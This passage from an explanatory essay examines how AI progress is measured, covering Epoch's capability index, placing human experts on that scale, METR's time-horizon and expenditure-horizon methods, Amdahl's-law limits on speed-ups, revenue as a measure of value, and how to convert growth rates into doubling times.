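2. Model B takes both. It scores 95 percent on the easy one, so its capability is about 3. It scores 50 percent on the hard one, so the hard benchmark's difficulty must also be about 3.
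3. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73 percent, one unit above its difficulty. Its capability is about 4, which puts it 3 units above Model A.

Nobody knows these numbers beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all at once. A program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The researchers had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

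The zero point and unit of these scores are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences, and so all the predictions, unchanged. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 7 and dividing every slope by 7 also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and it says absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves.

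Ratios of these scores are equally meaningless, because they depend on where the scale's zero is set. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI put the original GPT-4 at 125.8. GPT-5, at 150, scores 1.2 times as high. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the same two models scored 1.60 and 2.65, a ratio of 1.7. If Epoch had put its zero at GPT-4, the ratio would be infinite.

The same gain in capability multiplies the odds of success by a different factor on each benchmark. According to the formula, a gain of Δ*C* multiplies the odds by *e*^(*α*Δ*C*), where *α* is the benchmark's slope. The gap of 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 multiplies the odds by 2.9 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 67 on one with a slope of 4. A hundredfold rise in the odds takes 4.6 units on the first benchmark and 1.15 on the second. With Elo, the same number of points always multiplies the odds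 by the same factor.

The formula also reduces each model to one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71 percent of the variation on average. Epoch publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which may suit people who care about only one of them. A model's score can also change after its release, because Epoch re-estimates everything whenever new results come in.

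### Placing human experts on the scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries to make capability scores easier to interpret by including published human results on the same benchmarks. It treats each group of people as if it were another model.

| Group | Capability | Comparable AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | |
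| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Above every model in the data |

The lab estimated that the best AI models passed the experts around May 2025. It extended the trend in a straight line and projected that they would match the top performers around October 2027, with a 95 percent interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

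Most groups have only two to four results, and some of those come from very few people. On the hardest problems in the MATH mathematics benchmark, the score for skilled generalists is 40 percent, which comes from a single computer science PhD student. The top performers' level depends on two scores of 90 percent, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and one from the best player on GeoBench. The forecast interval leaves out the uncertainty in that level, so it is much too narrow.

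The lab also had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get a sensible ranking, because with all 38 the average person ranked above the experts. Several of the 8 were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The published results for average people came mostly from tests of common sense, which AI models had done badly on, so passing them raised people's scores a lot. Experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. When the lab filled in perfect scores for generalists and experts on tests that average people found easy, most of the expert groups moved back above the average person.

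Missing data therefore explain part of the problem, but probably not all of it. People who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can also answer simple questions about everyday situations. AI models often solve the chemistry problem but fail the simple questions, so tasks don't have the same order of difficulty for people and AI models.

Even with people on the scale, ratios between scores don't mean anything, because they depend on which benchmark is set to zero. An expert's 2.54 is 4.6 times the average person's 0.55. But the zero was originally set at WinoGrande, and when the lab removed that benchmark, it had to move the zero to another one, whose difficulty on the old scale was 0.776. Adding 0.776 to both scores converts them to the old scale and shrinks the ratio to 2.5.

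One reader called the claim that AI had passed average people and experts clearly false in some sense, since all of them are still employable. The lab answered that it claimed only that models match or beat experts' accuracy on particular sets of closed-ended problems under a time limit. It had said in the original post that matching experts on a benchmark doesn't mean a model can replace them at work.

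### Lewis's argument against capability scales

Lewis argued in August 2026 that the ECI can't show how large an improvement in capability is, even when nobody takes a ratio. He reasons that benchmarks only provide scores, so any distance between two models' capabilities has to come from the curve that converts scores into distances.

On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise in score from 50 to 73 percent is one unit of capability, and so is a rise from 88 to 95 percent. If capability instead rose in a straight line with the score, the second rise would be less than a third as large as the first, because it covers 7 percentage points instead of 23. Researchers have to choose between the two, and their choice determines which improvements count as equal.

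The data could in principle show which curve is right. Chess statisticians switched from a curve based on the normal distribution to the logistic because weaker players won more often than the old curve predicted. For AI benchmarks, the data are too noisy to tell. Lewis cites Epoch's own comparison of the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent. The two fitted almost equally well, explaining 86.4 and 86.8 percent of the variation.

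He considers this problem fairly minor, because a different curve would change the gaps between individual models but leave the overall trend much the same. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple ranking, so the graph would look similar even if Epoch discarded the distances between models and kept only their order.

Lewis is more concerned about the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, only shifted or stretched. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their time. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at detecting small differences, scores could keep rising at the same pace. The method can distinguish this from steady progress only if the shared curve is correct. If each benchmark's rising curve can have its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models. Lewis suspects that a change in the mix of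 benchmarks produced some of the apparent acceleration in 2024.

Suppose researchers could solve all these problems by assembling benchmarks with the same slope. Every unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, just as Elo points do for the odds of winning. Lewis accepts that this would be a real interval scale, but says it would measure how well models answer questions, not the ability the questions are meant to test. For the two pupils who scored 6 and 4 out of 10 in maths, the ratio of odds is 2.25, which is no better a measure of their relative ability than the ratio of their marks, even if the test was a perfect sample of maths questions.

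This last step doesn't depend on any flaw in the ECI, so better statistics can't answer it. It wouldn't apply if people cared only about the questions themselves, as they do when a benchmark consists of the work they want done. Lewis thinks people should replace broad claims about AI with specific ones where possible, and that economic measures such as revenue are the least bad summary, because they at least measure something people care about directly.

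### Epoch's claim and the replies

Epoch AI makes a stronger claim for its index than Lewis allows. It calls the scale linear and says that "in theory" a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though it adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. It also says that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress, which is true only if equal steps mean equal improvements.

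Researchers could at least check how "impressive" a jump between models is by asking people to compare jumps. The little evidence available is not encouraging. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change feel smaller, or that their estimates for older models were unreliable. Lewis thinks the step sizes simply follow from the method's assumptions.

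One reader of Lewis's essay replied that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" already agrees with him. If so, his criticism is really aimed at how other people use the graphs. But the reader gave no evidence, and at least Epoch doesn't fully agree, since it describes equal steps as equally impressive. Epoch does accept much of his case, because it warns that absolute values are meaningless and that other quantities may not be linear in ECI.

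Another reader argued that steady progress on a scale like Elo or the ECI is exponential improvement in different units. This holds arithmetically for a benchmark with a fixed slope. If capability rises by one unit a year on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the odds of success multiply by 2.7 every year. The same results form a straight line when plotted as capability and an exponential curve when plotted as odds. So a straight line on the ECI is not evidence against exponential progress, and an exponential curve in the odds doesn't show that intelligence is growing exponentially.

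A third reader pointed out that scientists and engineers often use measures whose scale is partly a matter of convention, and judge them by whether they predict the outcomes people need to know about. The ECI's method has passed one such test. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, and explained 85 percent of the variation. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62 percent, across the 18 with enough data. However, both the capability scores and the time horizon come from tests in controlled conditions, so the result doesn't show how well the scores predict performance at work.

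## Task length, reliability and work done

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Minutes have a true zero, so "a horizon 100 times as long" has a definite meaning. By this measure, AI has already improved by more than two orders of magnitude. METR estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which is 205 times as long. Estimating how much more work the newer model gets done is much harder.

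### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from a list of four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to greatly speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

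The measurement has three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

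The curve is the same logistic function *σ* that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

*p* = *σ*(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are therefore (*h*/*t*)^*β*. If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 1, the odds are 4 to 1 (80 percent success) on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 (20 percent success) on a four-hour task.

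If *β* stays the same, a horizon 100 times as long multiplies the odds of success on every task by 100^*β*. That is a factor of 100 when *β* is 1 but only 10 when *β* is 0.5.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon is therefore not the time an agent can work unsupervised, though people often read it that way. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could split them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

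The result also depends on whose time METR measures. Its professionals come to each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of some of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A two-hour task for a contractor might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The range from 5 to 18 suggests that the factor varies a good deal between tasks. If it were constant, using maintainers' times would shorten all horizons by the same proportion and leave the ratio between two models unchanged.

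### How firm the factor of 205 is

Aigazine reported that METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the penalty that keeps the parameters of its fitted curve from becoming extreme, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Even if GPT-4's horizon were exactly 3.5 minutes, that interval would put the improvement anywhere from 90x to 1,100x.

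The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, leaving few hard enough to show its limits. The lengths of the long tasks are also less reliable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable measured times for 29 percent of the 228 tasks in its enlarged suite and used an expert's estimate instead. Having too few tasks in the relevant range was a problem even before Opus 4.6. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were one to four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025.

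The choice of tasks can change the measured factor of improvement as much as a new model does. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The measured ratio between GPT-5 and GPT-4 therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the GPT-4 version, although the models had not changed.

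Nguyen and Fithian also found that equal ratios of human time don't always mean equal steps in difficulty. They estimated how difficulty for AI changes with the logarithm of human time from the data, rather than assuming a straight line. Difficulty rose almost linearly over most of the range but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the rise from 3.5 to 719 minutes, the easier part, up to 30 minutes, accounts for a factor of about 8.6 and the rest for a factor of 24.

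Fitting one curve to very different tasks also means that an agent could get a shorter time horizon by doing better on short tasks. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by about a quarter if someone edits the data to turn all its failures on short tasks into successes. The edit makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

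METR warns that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

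### Ord's constant failure rate

An agent that fails half the time is of limited use to someone who can't easily check its work, so many users care more about the 80 or 99 percent horizon. Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert between them in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

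*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50 percent horizon *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An AI succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long as the horizon, and an eighth of the time on tasks three times as long. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*), which is 0.32*h* at 80 percent and about *h*/69 at 99 percent. A 12-hour horizon at 50 percent corresponds to just under four hours at 80 percent and about ten minutes at 99 percent.

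In this model, a horizon 100 times as long means that fatal mistakes are 100 times rarer per minute of human work. If the old agent completed a task half the time, the new agent would complete it 99.3 percent of the time.

The model fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. METR originally gave the AI a 50 percent horizon of about 4 hours and 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, discusses this figure. Ord's rule predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. The next table extends both curves to 99 percent, with METR's curve calculated from its 50 and 80 percent figures.

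| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

Neither figure in the last row is reliable. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The two curves give the same horizon at 50 percent but differ by a factor of about 37 at 99 percent, so a 50 percent horizon is a very poor guide to how long a task someone can safely hand over without checking.

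Opus 4.5 is an extreme case. For the models in the original study, 80 percent horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50 percent horizons, compared with the factor of 3.1 that Ord's rule predicts. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

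The rule fails for a mix of easy and hard tasks, even if it holds for each kind separately. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80 percent at 38 minutes and to 50 percent at 2 hours 36 minutes. The 80 percent horizon is then 0.24 of the 50 percent one, because failures on the hard tasks lower the average quickly at first, while successes on the easy tasks slow its decline at longer task lengths.

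### Lewis's objection to the exponential

Time horizons have grown exponentially, doubling every few months. Gregory Lewis argues that this may reflect how long tasks take people and have little to do with AI. He suggests that the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. Suppose each step up in difficulty makes a task take a person ten times as long, so that tasks at four successive levels take 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes. If a model improves by one level a year, the difficulty it can handle rises steadily, but its time horizon grows tenfold every year.

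Research on human test-takers gives this some support. Their completion times tend to follow a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, and a more able person typically finishes in a constant fraction of the time a less able person takes. Lewis also found that the logarithm of METR's horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of its tasks that a model completes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about 6 percentage points. At that rate, the 205-fold increase from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 corresponds to about 46 points, and a hundredfold increase to about 40.

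Treating minutes as units of capability has strange results. Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes, METR's corrected value. The horizon for Opus 4.6 is 426 minutes longer, so a single version update would be a greater advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. He admits that this example may be unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its estimate is very uncertain. On the 80 percent horizon, the step was only about 40 percent as large as all earlier progress. But any exponential curve produces such cases. Measured in minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

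One argument for using time as the unit is that employers pay for labour by the hour. At $150 an hour, a 3.5-minute task is worth about $9 and a 12-hour task $1,800. A firm that used to save $9 each time an agent succeeded and now saves $1,800 has good reason to call that a 205-fold improvement, even if the model's ability rose steadily.

Lewis takes the reply seriously, but points out that it would have to apply to people too. A child who goes from learning times tables to earning a maths doctorate would have become many orders of magnitude better at maths. A model could then be 100 or 1,000 times better than the average expert and still be far below the best people, because an average physicist in 1915 might not have discovered general relativity in any number of hours.

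The two sides disagree about what to call the improvement, but both can accept all of METR's measurements. Minutes are a sensible unit for pricing contract work but a poor one for comparing the size of two advances in AI. Nguyen and Fithian's results favour the logarithm of task length for that comparison, except between 2 and 30 minutes. However, their difficulty scale also relies on a logistic curve, which is the kind of assumption that Lewis criticises in the ECI.

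### Tasks from real research work

The argument from wages holds only if a model with a 12-hour horizon can do tasks that an employer would otherwise pay a person 12 hours to do. Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that it often can't. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

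So the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, while the failure rate fell by a factor of only 1.4. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Ramez Naam used these figures and similar ones from Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools at OpenAI, he estimates that agents there reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes. His estimate for Google is about 9 minutes. Horizons projected from capability indices are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A straight line through OpenAI's two October results would cross 50 percent at a little over two hours, so the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is again much larger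 than a constant failure rate would produce.

Some of the discrepancy arises because METR uses people who don't know the project. Naam thinks this could account for as much as a factor of 10. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would keep the measured success rate down. But his comparison is a strong reason not to read METR's 12 hours as a day and a half of a particular employee's work.

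### The expenditure horizon

METR's time horizon reduces every result to a pass or a failure, and it doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026) proposes a measure that avoids both problems for tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster. The measure compares what an agent and a person achieve with the same amount of money, including the cost of any experiments. If *s*ₐ(*x*) is the agent's score for a budget of *x* dollars and *s*ₕ(*x*) is the human score, the expenditure horizon is the largest *x* at which *s*ₐ(*x*) is at least as high as *s*ₕ(*x*). Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so the two curves usually cross.

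METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that making training another 1 percent faster takes about 16 hours of work, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500. It then ran six agents, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds.

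GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the starting point when METR reran them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys a 1.2 percent improvement.

If a new agent did everything the old one did for a hundredth of the cost, an expenditure horizon could show none of that hundredfold gain.

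| Improvement in speed | Cost with people | Cost with the old agent | Cost with the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | $2,500 | $500 | $5 |
| 1.1% | $2,750 | $1,000 | $10 |
| 1.2% | $3,000 | $3,000 | $30 |
| More than 1.2% | Over $3,000 | Never | Never |

Both agents have an expenditure horizon of $3,000, because neither can get past 1.2 percent and people overtake them at the same budget. In METR's own data, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. A better set-up would probably have saved much of that money, but METR similarly didn't expect cheaper runs to change the horizons dramatically.

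METR also defines the cost saving as the most an agent can save compared with having people reach the same score. In the example, the old agent saves up to $2,000 by stopping at 1.0 percent, and the new one saves $2,970 by continuing to 1.2 percent. A hundredfold fall in the agent's costs raises the saving by less than 50 percent in this case, because the saving can't exceed what it would have cost to have people do the work.

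The expenditure horizon is undefined if agents beat people at every budget, because the curves then never cross. In its review of capability metrics, METR notes that one can still divide the human cost of a given score by the agent's cost of reaching it.

NanoGPT also shows only what agents can do alone. The Decoder considers this perhaps the study's biggest limitation, because researchers normally work with AI. METR agrees that people with agents might do much better than either alone, but measuring that would require an experiment in which some people work without AI.

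### A hundredfold gain on part of a job

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the overall gain. If a fraction *f* of the working time becomes *k* times faster and nothing else changes, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit the overall speed-up. Suppose a ten-hour job consists of five hours of coding and five hours of meetings and testing. If the coding becomes 100 times faster, it takes three minutes, and the whole job takes 5 hours and 3 minutes. The overall speed-up is 1.98x, and even instant coding would raise it only to 2x.

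| Share of the work that becomes 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98x |
| 90% | 9.2x |
| 99% | 50x |
| 100% | 100x |

Anthropic's own results show that AI can speed up a single task far more than it speeds up research and development as a whole. In one test, Claude made a piece of training code run 52 times faster, but developing a new model involves much more than running one program. In September 2026, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research and development.

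METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and published its findings on November 5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a newer estimate is that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This comparison assumes that equal steps on the index mean equal progress.

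Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's broader range for the acceleration is 1.3x to 3x, and that METR attributes about 80 percent of the gain to AI use. METR calls both estimates very uncertain. Outsiders can't check them properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

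Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect on their own work. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. Even if they were right, the overall factor could still be 2, since by the formula a 12-fold speed-up doubles the overall pace if it applies to about 55 percent of the work. The rest might be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next.

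People elsewhere give lower figures. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median self-reported gain was between 1.4x and 2x. Lewis notes that METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20 percent loss to a 20 percent gain, while the best time horizon rose from about one hour to five.

The gain can shrink further between writing software and getting it to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent (2.8x) but software releases by only 30 percent (1.3x), with no matching rise in downloads. If developers wrote code 2.8 times faster and nothing else changed, then by the formula coding would make up about 36 percent of the work behind a release. This estimate is rough, because some of the extra activity may be smaller or less useful changes.

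The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. A team whose data analysis becomes 100 times faster may run 50 analyses instead of one and find something it would otherwise have missed. Its results would improve, but it would finish its projects hardly any sooner. Someone also has to read all 50 analyses, so the part of the work that AI doesn't speed up may grow.

### Money as a measure of value

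One way around these problems is to ask what people would give up for AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power to one question and 40 percent of its staff to another. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone who would give up 40 percent of the staff must believe that agents make the remaining people at least 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). That is close to the figures in METR's survey and far below 12x.

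Revenue shows what customers pay, which is better evidence than what they say in a survey. As Lewis argues, what customers pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, but not how much more capable the new model is. Few people know whether to worry about an ECI score of 300, while almost everyone would care if unemployment doubled.

But revenue is price times quantity, and AI prices fall fast. Suppose a company sells a million answers at $1 each, then cuts the price to one cent and sells 50 million. It delivers 50 times as many answers, but its revenue halves. Most of the benefit goes to customers and doesn't appear in the company's accounts. A customer who pays $3 for a contract review that used to cost $300 adds only $3 to the seller's revenue.

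Revenue can also grow much faster than the technology improves. If two models are almost equally good and every customer picks the slightly better one, a tiny improvement can multiply a company's sales a hundredfold. Lewis mentions other distortions, including subsidised prices and circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another's purchases. Different economic measures also give different results. By his account, AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to detect.

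## From measurements to a rate of improvement

"A hundred times better in three years" gives a factor and a period. Measurements of AI progress usually come as a yearly factor or a doubling time, the time in which a growing quantity becomes twice as large. If something grows by a factor *F* in *T* years at a steady rate, these are

- yearly factor: *r* = *F*^(1/*T*)
- doubling time: *D* = *T* ÷ log₂ *F*
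- time to a factor of 100: 6.64 × *D*, because log₂ 100 is about 6.64

For a 100x improvement in three years, the yearly factor is 4.6 and the doubling time is 5.4 months (36 months ÷ 6.64 doublings). Dividing 100 by 3 gives the wrong yearly factor, because a gain of 33x a year would compound to about 36,000x in three years. For a price or an error rate, which should fall, *F* is the old value divided by the new one and *D* is a halving time.

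The yearly growth factor is *r* = 2^(1/*D*), where *D* is the doubling time in years, so halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor. If a quantity that grows 4x a year starts to grow "twice as fast", meaning that its doubling time halves, it grows 16x a year, not 8x.

### How long a hundredfold gain takes

The next table lists rates from the earlier sections, three time-horizon doubling times from METR (2026), and one new rate from the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun is useful because its task has stayed the same throughout. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants have cut the training time on standard hardware 33-fold since May 2024, from about 45 minutes to under two. If the latest of their 82 steps dates from July 2026, when METR wrote about the contest, training has sped up by about 5x a year.

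| Quantity | Source | Change per year | Time to a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest context windows, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 30x | 1.4 years |
| 50% time horizon, models since 2024 | METR | 17x | 1.6 years |
| 50% time horizon, models since 2023 | METR | 6.9x | 2.4 years |
| 50% time horizon, models since 2019 | METR | 3.6x | 3.6 years |
| Price of completed tasks | Emberson and Roodman | 13x | 1.8 years |
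| Cost of a science test at a fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5.3x | 2.8 years |
| Training compute for a fixed capability | Ho and colleagues | 6x | 2.6 years |
| Training time in the NanoGPT speedrun | The Decoder | 5x | 2.9 years |
| Failure rate on tasks from the labour market | *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* | 1.3x to 1.4x | 15 years or more |
| Computation per dollar of new chips | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.35x | 15 years |

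The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no row because, with its arbitrary zero, no gain in points amounts to a factor of 100.

Averaging the rows into one speed of AI progress would be a mistake. They measure different things, and some partly cause others. For example, cheaper training is one reason why horizons grow. Even for a single quantity, the result depends on what one averages. Suppose one study finds that a price falls 2x a year and another finds 50x. The ordinary mean of the factors is 26x, which gives a hundredfold fall in 1.4 years. The geometric mean is 10x, which gives 2 years. Averaging the times that each rate takes to produce a hundredfold fall, 6.6 and 1.2 years, gives 3.9 years.

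Some of the rates are also very uncertain. The 6x estimate for training compute ranges from 1x to 50x, so a hundredfold gain might take as little as 14 months or never come. And a trend on METR's tasks may not hold for other work. Naam reports that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, but the slower growth is a reason to be wary of applying the 17x a year to a company's projects.

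### A straight line through logarithms

Exponential growth appears as a straight line when the logarithm of the quantity is plotted against time. To estimate a doubling time, researchers take the base-2 logarithm of each model's result, plot it against the model's release date and fit a line. The slope is the number of doublings per year. For example, if models released in three successive years had horizons of 4, 16 and 60 minutes, the logarithms would be 2, 4 and 5.9. The fitted line would rise by 1.95 a year, giving a doubling time of about six months.

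A rate of improvement is easy to calculate, but it depends on choices that headlines seldom mention. METR's January 2026 update makes it possible to see how two of these choices, the start date and the set of tasks, affect the result. Brackets show 95 percent intervals where METR gave them.

| Models included | Doubling time on the old suite of 170 tasks | Doubling time on the new suite of 228 tasks |
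|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the new suite, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. The recent models are the better guide to the next few years if progress has sped up, but a short window exaggerates the trend if a few of them happened to score unusually well. The longest series also has a weakness, because METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused the old estimates.

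Changing the tasks also changes the measured rate. For models since 2023, the old suite gives a doubling time of 165 days, which is the "100 times in three years" of the opening example. On the new suite, a 100-fold increase takes 2.4 years. METR describes the new rate as 20 percent faster, which roughly matches the 21 percent drop in doubling time. But that drop means 26 percent more doublings a year, and it raises the yearly factor by 50 percent, from 4.6x to 6.9x.

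The new suite is probably better, since it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models. It also changed the software that runs the agents. When METR ran the old tasks in the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, so the ratio between their horizons doubled from 13 to 27. METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and random noise, and only a small part to the software.

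Later data have barely changed the two longer trends. Poleg, who charts METR's results file for 26 models up to April 2026, lists doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. At those rates, a factor of 100 would take 3.4 and 2.3 years, respectively.

Researchers also have to decide which models to include. They usually want the frontier, the best performance any system reaches at a given date, but a model can be the best in different ways. Using the same data, Ho and colleagues found that the training compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of 6 a year when they included the most capable models, and by a factor of 9 when they included the models that got the most capability from their compute.

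Including unreleased models can also change the measured acceleration. Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the recent acceleration of its models at 1.7x. METR arrived at 1.9x because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR also warned that progress during the earlier baseline period may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

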